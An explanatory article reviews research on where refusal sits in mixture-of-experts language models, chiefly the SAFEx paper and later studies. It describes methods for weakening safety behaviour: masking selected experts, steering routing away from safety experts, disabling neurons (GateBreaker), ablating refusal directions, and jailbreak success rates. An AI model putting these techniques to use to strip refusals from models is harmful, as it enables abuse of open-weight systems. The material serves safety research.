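# SAFEx and safety-critical experts: where refusal sits in mixture-of-experts language models

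## Mixture-of-experts models and the question of where refusal sits

In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model, many layers contain several parallel sub-networks, called experts, and only a few experts in each of these layers process a given token (a word or part of a word). OpenAI's gpt-oss, Meta's Llama 4 and several models in Alibaba's Qwen series have this design. Developers train such models to refuse harmful requests, for example requests for help with fraud. Researchers at Shenzhen University and ByteDance argued in *SAFEx* (2025) that this refusal depends on a small number of experts, but other researchers have since disagreed.

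### Inside an MoE layer

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer takes a vector, or list of numbers, for each token and updates it in two steps. Attention first adds information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network transforms each vector separately. A dense model uses all its parameters, the numbers set during training, to process every token, so adding parameters increases the computation per token.

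Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, showed a practical way around this. They built layers with up to thousands of feed-forward networks and trained a small gating network, now usually called the router, to choose a few for each input. Their largest models had 137 billion parameters, most of them unused for any given input. Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, traces the idea of a gate that divides work among experts back to 1991, but in the early versions all the experts usually ran. Later developers used the sparse version in transformers, where an MoE layer replaces the feed-forward network and leaves attention unchanged.

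Suppose a layer has four experts and sends each token to two of them. The router compares the token's vector with one learned vector per expert and converts the four comparisons into scores that add up to 1, say 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. Only the first two experts run for this token. The layer multiplies the first expert's output by 0.50 and the second's by 0.30, adds both to the vector that came in, and passes the sum to the next layer, which repeats the process with its own router and experts.

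Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMoE*, write the general form like this (with slightly different symbols, and leaving out a normalisation step):

$$h_t = u_t + \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_{i,t}\,E_i(u_t)$$

$$g_{i,t} = \begin{cases} s_{i,t} & \text{if } s_{i,t} \text{ is among the } k \text{ highest scores for token } t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$$s_{i,t} = \mathrm{Softmax}_i\left(u_t \cdot e_i\right)$$

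$u_t$ is the vector for token $t$ after attention, and $h_t$ is the vector that leaves the layer. $N$ is the number of experts in the layer, $E_i$ is the $i$-th expert, and $e_i$ is the router's learned vector for that expert. The resulting score is $s_{i,t}$. The softmax function makes the $N$ scores positive and makes them add up to 1. In top-k routing, the weight $g_{i,t}$ is zero for all but the $k$ experts with the highest scores. The computer can skip any expert whose weight is zero, which is where the saving comes from. Implementations differ. In the version Li gives, the weights of the chosen experts add up to 1, so 0.50 and 0.30 in the example would become 0.625 and 0.375.

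A researcher can easily record which experts have a non-zero weight, but that record doesn't show what $E_i(u_t)$ contains. An expert can run on nearly every harmful request and add nothing relevant to refusing it. The term $u_t$ also passes through the layer whatever the router does, and it carries everything that attention and the earlier layers have written into it, including any information relevant to refusal.

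How often an expert runs also depends on engineering choices that have little to do with content. Shazeer and colleagues noticed that their gating network tended to select the same few experts, because those experts trained faster and were then selected even more often. They added a training penalty that pushed the experts towards equal importance, and most later designs include a similar mechanism. Routing is therefore a compromise between sending each token to the experts that suit it and keeping all the experts in use.

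### The size of Qwen3-30B-A3B

Much of the evidence about refusal in MoE models comes from Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has about 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the model has 48 layers with 128 experts each, and 8 experts per layer run for each token. Each token therefore passes through 384 of the model's 6,144 experts. Within a single layer, there are about 1.4 trillion ways to pick 8 experts out of 128.

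Qwen's model card for a July 2025 update of the model gives the more exact totals of 30.5 billion parameters and 3.3 billion active ones. The model therefore uses about 11% of its parameters for each token but only 6.25% of its experts, because some of its other parts always run. Each expert consists of three 2,048-by-768 matrices, or about 4.7 million parameters, going by the dimensions in *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026). All 6,144 experts together hold about 29 billion parameters, and the 384 that run for one token hold about 1.8 billion. The remaining 1.5 billion active parameters belong to attention, the routers and the tables that turn tokens into vectors and back.

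The experts thus hold 95% of the model's parameters but only a little over half of those active on a given token. A search for refusal among the experts alone leaves out nearly half of the active parameters. A single expert holds about 0.015% of the model's parameters, so it would be surprising if behaviour as general as refusal depended on only a few experts.

The Qwen3 family also includes six dense models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. The Qwen Team reports that its MoE base models (the versions before chat training) perform about as well as dense ones trained on the same data while activating a fifth as many parameters. This efficiency is the main reason developers accept the extra complexity of routing.

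### Shared experts

Qwen3-30B-A3B has only routed experts, meaning experts that run when the router picks them. Many other models add one or more shared experts, which process every token whatever the router chooses. Dai and colleagues introduced them into DeepSeek's models to deal with duplication. If tokens of every kind need some piece of common knowledge, such as basic grammar, then many routed experts will each learn their own copy of it. A shared expert can hold that knowledge once and leave the others free to specialise. In the formula it appears as an extra term with no router weight in front:

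$$h_t = u_t + \sum_{j=1}^{S} E^{\text{shared}}_j(u_t) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_{i,t}\,E_i(u_t)$$

where $S$ is the number of shared experts and $N$ now counts only the routed ones.

Developers have changed their minds about whether shared experts are worth adding. The Qwen Team used them in its Qwen2.5 MoE model, dropped them for Qwen3, and has since brought them back. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has one per layer, according to *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026). The *Hunyuan-A13B Technical Report* (2026), on a model from Tencent, reports that models without a shared expert tended to do worse in experiments, while adding a second or third brought little or no benefit.

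Meng, Hindriks and colleagues (2026), in *SEAL*, a proposal for a defence that relies on shared experts, list the open-weight families that have them. The list takes in DeepSeek's V2, V3, R1 and V4, the GLM-4.5 to 4.7 series, Kimi K2, Llama 4 and Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card adds that company's newer model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b is an exception, with routed experts only. The counts per MoE layer vary a good deal:

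| Model | Routed experts | Routed experts active per token | Shared experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 4 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 128 | 8 | 1 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 64 | 8 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 256 | 8 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 384 | 6 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 896 | 16 | 2 |

Watching the router cannot show whether a shared expert takes part in refusal, because that expert runs on harmful and harmless requests alike, even if its output differs between them. In DeepSeek's newest design in the table, the first three MoE layers have no learned routing, according to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). A fixed function of each token's identity determines which experts it goes to. In those layers the same word reaches the same experts in a recipe and in a request for a weapon, so any difference in routing between two sets of prompts can only reflect their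 vocabulary.

### How models come to refuse, and how researchers measure it

After pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, a language model continues text and has no particular tendency to refuse requests. Refusal comes mostly from later training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to produce the replies in example conversations, some of which pair a harmful request with a polite refusal. Preference training uses comparisons between replies. Meng and colleagues, for instance, use direct preference optimization, which takes a safe and an unsafe reply to the same request and adjusts the weights to make the safe one more likely relative to the unsafe one. Developers can also train a small model to imitate a larger one, as the Qwen Team did for the smaller Qwen3 models, and the small model presumably learns the larger model's refusals too.

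The usual measure of the result is the refusal rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model declines. A model that declines 450 requests out of 500 has a refusal rate of 90%. *SAFEX* compares this rate before and after masking, which means switching off chosen experts to see what behaviour changes. Work on attacks and defences more often reports the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers when someone tries to defeat its safeguards. The attempt may be a jailbreak, a prompt reworded or framed so that the model answers a request it would normally refuse, or a change to the model itself. If jailbreaks get the same model to answer 200 of the 500 requests, the attack success rate is 40%.

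The two rates often add up to roughly 100%, but not when a model neither refuses nor gives a usable answer. Masking can damage a model's ability to write coherently as well as its refusals, and an incoherent reply lowers the refusal rate without helping anyone do harm. A fall in refusals is therefore easier to interpret alongside a test of the model's general ability. A high refusal rate can also mislead, since a model that declined everything would score 100%.

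### What open weights change

When a company offers a model only through its own service, users can do little except send it text. The company can screen requests, watch for abuse and fix weaknesses it learns about. Releasing open weights means publishing the model's parameters, so users can run it on their own machines. The Qwen Team released all the Qwen3 models this way under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. In July 2026, Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reported that developers could download, modify, fine-tune and locally run Kimi K3, a far larger model.

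Meng and colleagues distinguish adversaries by their access. Some can only write prompts, while others can train the model further on data of their choosing, or read and edit its parameters directly. Anyone who holds the weights can do all of this. Refusal depends on these parameters, so anyone who can change them can weaken it, and the developer cannot recall copies already in circulation. Further training can weaken refusal in dense models too, but an MoE model might also give attackers a short list of parts to remove, if refusal really does depend on a few experts. The same access lets outside researchers run masking experiments.

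Nothing in the training methods described above determines where in the network refusal ends up. Li points out that an expert receives no training signal from a token the router does not send to it. Safety training should therefore mainly change the experts that already run on harmful requests, so refusal could gather in a few places. But attention and any shared experts run on every token, so ordinary training of the whole model can change them with every example, and refusal could spread through them too. Only experiments on trained models can show how much refusal gathers or spreads.

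Researchers who have run such experiments disagree about where refusal sits. *SAFEx* argues that a few experts are responsible for refusal and can be identified by recording which experts run most often on different kinds of prompt. Others argue that refusal is spread across many experts and other parts of the model, or that routing does not reveal where it sits.

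## The case that a few experts carry refusal

*SAFEX* starts from the observation that when an MoE model receives a plainly harmful request, the router repeatedly sends tokens to certain experts. If the researchers switch those experts off, the model answers some requests that it used to refuse. If they instead leave the experts on and turn the request into a jailbreak, the router favours different experts and the model also answers more often. The researchers call this dependence on particular experts at particular places in the model "positional vulnerability", and they regard it as a weakness specific to MoE models because a dense model has no router that could send a token past the parameters that safe behaviour depends on.

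### Finding the experts that run most

SAFEx compares routing on three sets of prompts. The first contains plain harmful requests from five published benchmarks, on sixteen topics that include scams, privacy and suicide. Thirteen topics have almost equal shares of the set, and three are rare. The second contains the same requests rewritten as jailbreaks, through paraphrase, small adversarial changes to the text or a new framing. Because the requests have the same harmful aims, a difference in routing between these two sets should come from the rewording and its effect on the reply, not from the topic. The third contains only harmless requests.

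For each expert, the researchers measured an activation frequency, the share of tokens that the expert processes:

$$p(e \mid X) = \frac{\text{tokens in } X \text{ that expert } e \text{ processes}}{\text{all tokens in } X}$$

Here $X$ is a sample of prompts together with the model's replies. An expert that runs on 300 of 1,000 tokens has a frequency of 30%. Whether a frequency is high depends on the model, since the average is 6.25% in Qwen3-30B-A3B but 25% in Mixtral-8x7B, which runs 2 of the 8 experts in each layer. Because the count includes the reply, an expert can also have a high frequency because it runs often while the model writes a refusal.

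A ranking by frequency depends partly on which prompts happen to be in the sample. To reduce this dependence, *SAFEX* borrows an idea from statistics called stability selection, which keeps only those variables that turn up repeatedly when an analyst reruns an analysis on different subsets of the data. The researchers draw several samples from each set of prompts, rank the experts separately in each sample, and keep only the experts that make the top group every time. They call this Stability-based Expert Selection (SES):

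$$E_{\text{top}}(D) = \bigcap_{k=1}^{K} \text{Top-}N\left(X^{(k)}\right)$$

$D$ is one of the three sets of prompts, $X^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th of $K$ samples from it, and Top-$N$ picks the $N$ experts with the highest frequencies in that sample. The intersection keeps only the experts that are in all $K$ lists.

Suppose a layer has six experts, two of which run for each token, and we keep the top three from each of three samples of plain harmful prompts. The frequencies in this invented example are:

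| Expert | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 55% | 60% | 58% |
| B | 50% | 45% | 40% | 45% |
| C | 30% | 25% | 15% | 23% |
| D | 25% | 35% | 30% | 30% |
| E | 20% | 25% | 35% | 27% |
| F | 15% | 15% | 20% | 17% |

The top three are A, B and C in the first sample, A, B and D in the second, and A, B and E in the third. Only A and B are in every list, so SES keeps those two. A ranking by average frequency would also have kept D, which was in the top three only once.

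### Detection experts and control experts

The next step compares the stable experts for plain harmful prompts with those for jailbreaks. *SAFEX* sorts them into a Harmful Content Detection Group (HCDG) and a Harmful Response Control Group (HRCG):

$$\text{HCDG} = E_{\text{top}}(\text{plain}) \cap E_{\text{top}}(\text{jailbreak})$$

$$\text{HRCG} = E_{\text{top}}(\text{plain}) \setminus E_{\text{top}}(\text{jailbreak})$$

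The detection group contains the experts that are stable for both plain harmful prompts and jailbreaks, and the control group contains those that are stable only for plain harmful prompts. If the stable experts for jailbreaks in the example were A and E, then A would be a detection expert, B would be a control expert, and E would belong to neither group.

The reasoning is that plain requests and jailbreaks both contain harmful content, so experts that activate often on both probably detect it. Models refuse plain requests much more often than jailbreaks, so experts that activate often only on plain requests probably help produce the refusal.

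These labels are guesses until someone tests them. They could be wrong because neither definition uses the harmless prompts. An expert that does something almost every text needs, such as handling punctuation, could run constantly on both harmful sets and land in the detection group. It could also land in the control group if the odd wording of jailbreaks pushed it down the ranking. *SAFEX* reports that routing on harmless prompts resembles routing on plain harmful ones. In its charts for Mixtral, six of the ten most active experts on plain harmful prompts are also among the ten most active on harmless prompts. The case for the two groups therefore depends on the results of examining the experts' outputs and switching experts off.

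### Probing the detection group

For the detection group, SAFEx used linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from a weighted sum of numbers taken from inside a model. Here the numbers were one expert's output, averaged over the tokens of a prompt, and the label was "harmful" or "harmless". If the probe does well on prompts it wasn't trained on, the expert's output contains information about whether the request is harmful.

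The researchers trained a separate probe for each detection expert in Mixtral, DeepSeek-MoE-16B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, and for five randomly chosen experts from nearby positions as a comparison. *SAFEx* reports that in all three models the probes for detection experts scored higher on accuracy, precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful), recall (the share of harmful prompts that are flagged) and F1, which combines precision and recall.

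The comparison with random experts makes this more convincing than the frequency counts alone. But the chart scales start at about 0.7, so probes on the random experts also seem to have done far better than guessing. This is expected, because the vectors entering every expert already contain information about the prompt. The detection experts apparently carry a clearer signal than many other experts that also have it. A probe also can't show that this signal affects whether the model refuses.

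### Masking the control group

The second test bears more directly on refusal. The researchers masked the whole control group in each of four models, so that the router had to use other experts, and measured the refusal rate on plain harmful requests. According to the *SAFEX* slides, this was meant to test whether the control experts cause refusal or merely accompany it. The shares in the table are based on the totals of routed experts that *Frequency Is Not Sensitivity* (Siddiky, Zhu and Dong, 2026) lists for the same models.

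| Model | Routed experts | Masked | Share masked | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,144 | 12 | 0.20% | 93.6% | 71.6% | 22.0 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 1,440 | 5 | 0.35% | 87.4% | 65.0% | 22.4 |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 1,728 | 5 | 0.29% | 85.2% | 64.4% | 20.8 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 256 | 2 | 0.78% | 70.8% | 51.2% | 19.6 |

In every model SAFEx tested, masking less than 1% of the routed experts lowered the refusal rate by about 20 percentage points. The drops are much too large to be chance. All the rates are multiples of 0.2%, which is consistent with a test set of 500 prompts, and the usual sampling error for a set that size is only about two points. If so, masking 12 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B removed 110 of the 468 refusals.

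The drop is similar in models with quite different designs. Qwen1.5-MoE has four shared experts per layer and DeepSeek-MoE-16B has two, all of which kept running. The other two models have none. If shared experts could easily take over refusal when routed experts fail, the drop should be smaller in the models that have them. The table shows no such pattern, but four models are too few to rule out that shared experts can do this.

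The tiny shares in the table understate how much of the models' computation the masking affected, because SES picks experts that run often. Each of the 12 masked experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B can run at most once per token, and the model makes 384 expert runs per token, so masking affected at most about 3% of those runs. The same calculation gives upper limits of about 3% for DeepSeek-MoE-16B and Mixtral and 5% for Qwen1.5-MoE. Still, 3% is small compared with a loss of almost a quarter of all refusals.

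Masking the control group weakened refusal but did not make it collapse. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the refusal rate fell from 93.6% to 71.6%, a drop of 22 percentage points that the abstract gives as 22%. After masking, that model still refused about 77% as many requests as before, and the others refused between 72% and 76% as many. Most of what makes these models refuse must therefore lie outside the control group, or other parts must be able to take over its role. *SAFEX* also states that disturbing a single expert can significantly compromise safety, but its masking results are for whole groups, the smallest of which has two experts.

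### Does it matter which experts are masked?

Some of the best evidence in SAFEx comes from repeating the Qwen3-30B-A3B experiment without SES. Selecting experts by frequency, without the stability requirement, gave a control group of 15 experts. Masking them lowered the refusal rate from 93.6% to 86.6%, a drop of only 7 points. Masking the smaller SES group had three times the effect, so the result can't be explained as the effect of masking any dozen frequently used experts.

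However, this compares two methods of selecting experts, not selection with chance. A natural control would be to mask many random groups of 12 experts, ideally ones that run as often as the selected ones, and measure how far refusals fall. A test of the masked model's general ability would also help. The first version of *SAFEX* reports neither check, and neither do the abstract and slides for the conference version, which adds a repair based on light fine-tuning of selected experts. Siddiky and colleagues did run random controls on all four models. When they chose experts by a different frequency measure, refusals fell only slightly.

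### Are MoE models easier to jailbreak?

*SAFEX* also measures how jailbreaks affect the same four models, with no masking, and compares three of them with dense models from the same developers:

| MoE model | Drop under jailbreaks | Dense model | Drop under jailbreaks | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93.6% to 45.2% (48.4 points) | Qwen3-32B | 92.6% to 64.8% (27.8 points) | 20.6 |
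| Qwen1.5-MoE | 87.4% to 52.0% (35.4 points) | Qwen1.5-32B | 88.0% to 54.8% (33.2 points) | 2.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 70.8% to 47.0% (23.8 points) | Mistral-7B | 69.8% to 48.4% (21.4 points) | 2.4 |

DeepSeek-MoE-16B, which had no dense partner, fell by 32.8 points.

SAFEx concludes that MoE models are significantly more susceptible to jailbreaks than dense models, based on a large gap in the Qwen3 pair. The gap in the other two pairs is only a little over two points, which is within the sampling error for sets of about 500 prompts. The paired models also differ in more than architecture. The dense Qwen3 model uses about ten times as many parameters per token as its MoE partner, and Mistral-7B is far smaller in total than Mixtral. One large gap in three pairs is weak evidence for a general difference between MoE and dense models, and something particular to Qwen3-30B-A3B could explain that gap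 just as well.

The jailbreak figures are more useful for judging the control group. If jailbreaks worked only by steering tokens away from the control experts, masking those experts should lower the refusal rate about as much as a jailbreak does. In Mixtral it nearly does, with a drop of 19.6 points against 23.8. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, masking lowers the rate by 22.0 points and jailbreaks lower it by 48.4, so more than half of the jailbreaks' effect needs another explanation, perhaps that the jailbreak hides the harmful aim from the model.

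### Moving refusal up as well as down

Independent support for the idea that experts influence refusal comes from Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, a study from several universities and Adobe Research that appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026. They looked for experts in a different way. Where *SAFEX* compares two kinds of prompt, they kept the harmful question the same and compared two replies to it, a refusal and a harmful answer. For each expert they calculated a difference in activation rates:

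$$\Delta = p(\text{expert runs in refusals}) - p(\text{expert runs in harmful answers})$$

An expert that runs on 30% of the tokens in refusals and 10% of those in harmful answers scores +0.20, which links it with refusing. Without changing the weights, the researchers then changed the routing in six models to either favour the experts linked with safe replies or do the reverse.

The main measure was the share of replies that a separate classifier judged safe. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, steering towards safety raised this share from 7% to 27% on a set of jailbreak prompts, a gain as large as any in the study. Steering away from safety lowered it from 100% to 74% on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions. Steering alone lowered the share most in Mixtral, from 66% to 25% on a set of 100 malicious requests.

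The gains are valuable evidence because damaging a model can easily remove a behaviour but is less likely to improve one. To check for blanket refusal, Fayyaz and colleagues tried 100 harmless requests containing misleading verbs, such as one asking how to "capture" precious moments. Every model answered all of them in every condition. Another language model rated the fluency of replies to harmless requests, and Qwen3-30B-A3B's score fell only from 99 to 96 out of 100 under unsafe steering. A model can lose ability and still write fluently, but these checks make it unlikely that general damage explains the results.

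The method used to find the experts has a weakness. The refusals in the paired replies were stock sentences, such as an apology followed by a statement that the model can't assist. An expert that specialises in apologetic phrases would score highly even if it played no part in the decision to refuse. However, the same experts also affected refusal on several sets of harmful requests that the researchers had not used to select them, and a routing change that alters whether the model gives a harmful answer changes more than its phrasing.

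The study gives less support to the claim that refusal depends on only a few experts. To make Qwen3-30B-A3B less safe, Fayyaz and colleagues changed the routing of 485 experts, about 8% of the total and 40 times as many as the 12 in *SAFEX*. Safe replies on AdvBench fell by 26 points, close to the 22-point fall in refusals that *SAFEX* reports, although the tests and measures differ. Across the six models, the number of experts changed ranged from about 2% to 13% of the total. The researchers chose these numbers by trying different settings and weighing the effect against fluency, so they aren't the smallest numbers that would work. Steering the same Qwen model towards safety required changing only 15 experts, perhaps because forcing an expert to run on every token has a stronger effect than preventing it from running.

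Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that similar experts can often make up for a lost one, because training spreads the work among experts. If so, refusal could depend on the experts as a whole and still survive the loss of most small groups, and the 12 experts in *SAFEx* would be unusually important. *GateBreaker* (Wu, Behrouzi and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) reported larger losses of refusal than masking or steering alone produced in either study. Disabling a small share of the neurons in selected experts raised the average attack success rate over eight MoE models from 7.4% to 64.9%.

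## The case that routing does not show where refusal sits

Suppose a router picks experts mainly by a text's topic and style. A request for help with bank fraud would then go to experts that handle text about banks and money, whether the model refused or answered. The refusal could come from what those experts compute, from attention, or from both. A list of the most frequently chosen experts would mostly reflect the topics and style of the test prompts. Masking the listed experts might still lower the refusal rate, because it changes the input to later layers, but the drop wouldn't show that refusal sits in those experts.

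Studies from 2026 support much of this account, but most of them measured something slightly different from what SAFEx measured, so SAFEx's defenders have an answer to each point.

### Refusal or subject matter

One way to find out what routing responds to is to change whether a model refuses while keeping the subject the same, and then to change the subject. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, did this in three comparisons. They measured the difference between two routing patterns with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

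$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \ln\frac{Q_i}{M_i}, \qquad M_i = \frac{P_i + Q_i}{2}$$

$P_i$ and $Q_i$ are the router's scores for expert $i$ on the two texts. The divergence is zero when the scores are identical. For example, suppose a layer runs the two highest-scoring of its four experts, and the scores on the first text are 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. If the second text swaps the first two scores, the divergence is about 0.025 and the same two experts run. If it reverses the order of all four, the divergence is about 0.24 and the other two experts run.

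The researchers had each model process a refusal and a compliant answer to the same harmful request, and compared the routing. They also compared routing between refusals of different harmful requests. In all three models tested, routing differed less between the two replies to one request than between refusals of different requests.

The second comparison used harmless coding and translation tasks, each with and without wording that made the model refuse. The refusal wording shifted routing by only 0.0346 for one kind of task and 0.0098 for the other. Switching between coding and translation shifted routing much more, even when the model refused both.

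The third comparison paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and with the same structure. The average divergence was 0.1006, compared with 0.2362 and 0.2282 for two sets of randomly paired requests. Harmful intent therefore seems to affect routing, though the divergence is less than half that between randomly paired requests. Some of it may come from the words that had to change to make the request harmless.

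These results weaken the reasoning behind SAFEx's control group, the experts that rank high on plain harmful requests but not on jailbreaks. If routing depends mainly on content, an expert could drop out of the top ranks because a jailbreak's text is different, whether or not the model refuses.

However, measurements of overall routing can easily miss a change in a few experts. Suppose Qwen3-30B-A3B swapped one expert in each of 12 layers when it refused instead of answering. The two replies would still share an average of 7.75 of the eight experts used per layer. Routing can therefore follow subject matter for almost all experts and still depend on refusal for a few. Fayyaz and colleagues also held the question fixed and compared two replies, and they found experts that ran much more often in one reply than in the other.

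Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) reported the same kind of comparisons a few months earlier in *RASET*. The two teams overlap almost entirely, so the studies count as one body of evidence. *RASET*, which mainly presents an attack, also found that changing a few experts could make a model answer requests it had refused. On harmful prompts, the changed model still shared an average of 5.66 of its top eight experts per layer with the original. Zhang and colleagues concluded that refusal often happens inside the experts that a topic would activate anyway. This is evidence against a special route for refusals, but it is consistent with SAFEx's finding that safe behaviour can depend heavily on a few experts.

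### Do the experts that stand out carry the refusal?

An expert's output may contain a usable refusal signal regardless of how often the expert runs. In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) looked for that signal in gpt-oss-20b, Mixtral-8x7B and OLMoE-1B-7B, a smaller open model. They built on work by Arditi and colleagues (2024), who averaged a dense model's internal vectors over harmful prompts and subtracted the average over harmless ones. The difference is a direction associated with refusal, and removing it while the model runs suppresses refusals.

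Marbut and colleagues first applied this method to whole layers of the three MoE models, where it produced attack success rates of 66% to 94%. They then calculated a separate direction from the output of each single expert, to see which experts held a direction that worked. For comparison with routing, they scored each expert like this:

$$\text{diff}_e = f_e(\text{harmful}) - f_e(\text{harmless})$$

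Here $f_e$ is how often expert $e$ ranks first in its layer, counted over the last five tokens of 200 prompts of each kind. Routing statistics would pick out the experts with a large difference in either direction. If these experts carry the refusal signal, their directions should suppress refusal better than those of randomly chosen experts.

The table gives the average attack success rate, first for experts picked by routing and then for experts picked at random, based on short replies to 25 harmful prompts. Each column uses a different system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the user's message.

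| Model | No system prompt | Short instruction to refuse | Longer safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 32% / 12% | 20% / 10% | 19% / 13% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 25% / 23% | 4% / 21% | 6% / 13% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 27% / 28% | 33% / 27% | 41% / 41% |

The routing-picked experts did significantly better than random ones only in gpt-oss-20b. In Mixtral they did worse under both safety prompts. The comparison somewhat favors the random experts, because the researchers had discarded the least promising directions from both groups.

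Even in gpt-oss-20b, a few experts seem to stand out only when one counts just the top-ranked expert for each token. The model runs four experts per layer for each token, and the first has only about 1.1 times the weight of the fourth. Together the four hold 15% of the router's total score, compared with 12.5% if all 32 experts scored equally. Marbut and colleagues measured the entropy of the differences, which is low when a few experts account for most of them. When they counted all four experts instead of one, the entropy rose by 38%. It rose by about 44% in OLMoE and hardly changed in Mixtral, where it was already high. The objection may also apply to SAFEx, because the first version of *SAFEX* defines activation frequency as if each token used one expert per layer, although all the models it tested run several.

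Some of the refusal signal also seems to lie outside the experts. When the researchers chose the location freely, the direction from a single expert achieved 78% of the whole-layer effect on average. At the location chosen by the whole-layer method, one expert achieved 54% and all the layer's experts together 61%. Marbut and colleagues attribute the gap to what attention and earlier layers have written into the token's vector, which the whole-layer direction also includes. With a safety system prompt, the experts' share at this location fell from about three quarters to less than half. The researchers suggest that attention handles refusals prompted by instructions in the context, while the experts hold refusal learned in training, but they did not test attention separately.

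Mixtral provides better evidence than gpt-oss-20b that refusal partly bypasses the experts. In Mixtral, steering with one expert at the fixed location left 48% of replies as refusals, and using all the layer's experts left 68%, compared with 9% for whole-layer steering. In gpt-oss-20b, the same one-expert method left only 3% of replies as refusals, but 59% neither refused nor answered, so the low attack success rate mostly reflects broken replies.

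Marbut and colleagues suggest how their result could be compatible with SAFEx. Their score compares harmful prompts with harmless ones before the model starts to reply, so it may find experts that detect harm and miss those that produce the refusal. SAFEx derives its control group from a different contrast and includes the reply in its counts. An expert can also be necessary for refusal even if its output doesn't provide a good direction for steering. This defence is reasonable, but it relies more on the contrast between plain requests and jailbreaks, which the evidence on subject matter weakens most.

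*Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (Siddiky, 2026), a study written for a university course, compared routing on ten harmless and ten harmful prompts. The router used 216 of Mixtral's 256 experts at similar rates on both. Another 22 ran noticeably more often on harmless prompts, and 18 on harmful ones. The 174 busiest experts accounted for 80% of routing on harmful prompts, and the 176 busiest accounted for the same share on harmless ones. Siddiky concludes that safety-relevant routing is spread out. But ten prompts per group are very few, and some experts could have a special role even if the router uses most of them widely; SAFEx masked only two experts in this model.

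### How stable is a stable expert?

SAFEx draws its repeated samples from the same set of prompts, so its stability requirement reduces the risk that a result depends on one chance sample but does not test whether the result holds for other kinds of prompts. Translating the prompts is a demanding test of this, because it preserves the meaning of a request while changing almost all of its words.

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, ran such a test on Sarvam-30B, an open reasoning model for English and the major Indian languages. They used 100 harmful requests, each with a harmless counterpart, in English and five Indian languages. For each language and MoE layer, they picked the ten experts whose use correlated most strongly with whether a prompt was harmful. They then compared the English list with those for the other languages using the Jaccard index, which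 is the number of experts in both lists divided by the number in either.

The average overlap peaked at 0.43 in the middle of the network, or about six shared experts out of ten. By the last layer it fell to 0.027, slightly below the 0.041 expected for two random lists. Kompella and Mahajan found the same rise and fall in Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model behind SAFEx's best-known result. That model also answered 28% of harmful prompts in Indian languages, compared with 7% in English.

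A control group found with English prompts might therefore miss the experts that matter in Hindi or Tamil. The overlap may also be low because harmfulness has little effect on routing in the last layer, so that each top-ten list there is mostly noise. When the researchers looked at routing by category of harm, the overlap in the last layer was 0.117, nearly three times the level expected by chance, which suggests that the method does not fail completely. Experts linked to a category of harm were thus more consistent across languages than experts linked to harm in general.

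In other respects the study supports SAFEx. In the middle layers of Sarvam-30B, the internal direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts is almost the same in every language, with a cosine similarity of 0.90 to 0.95 (1 means identical). The change that accompanies a refusal comes mainly in late layers, in a direction almost unrelated to the harmfulness direction. This resembles SAFEx's division between detecting harm and controlling the response, and suggests that detection experts should transfer between languages better than control experts.

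However, the late stage also involves shared experts and attention, whose influence routing records would not reveal. In Sarvam-30B, a shared expert in the last layer helps push the model towards refusing, while attention in that layer pushes against it. Halving the attention output made the model refuse 54% of the harmful prompts it had been answering, with only a 9% rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Qwen3-30B-A3B has no shared experts, but Kompella and Mahajan estimated that attention in one late layer opposes refusal about as strongly as the experts in another promote it.

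### What a drop in refusals can prove

Masking provides stronger evidence than counting, but it changes more than the masked expert's output. The router selects the next-best expert instead, later layers receive different vectors, and their routers may choose different experts. Any fall in refusals therefore reflects all of these changes together.

The control group may also include experts that are just as active on harmless prompts, since SAFEx's definition doesn't exclude them. Siddiky's results on Mixtral are a reason to take this possibility seriously. Suppressing the five experts that most favoured *harmless* prompts reduced refusals among 100 harmful prompts from 24 to 14. Suppressing five experts chosen in a similar way, but by how sensitive the model's prediction error was to their routing, reduced refusals from 34 to 22.

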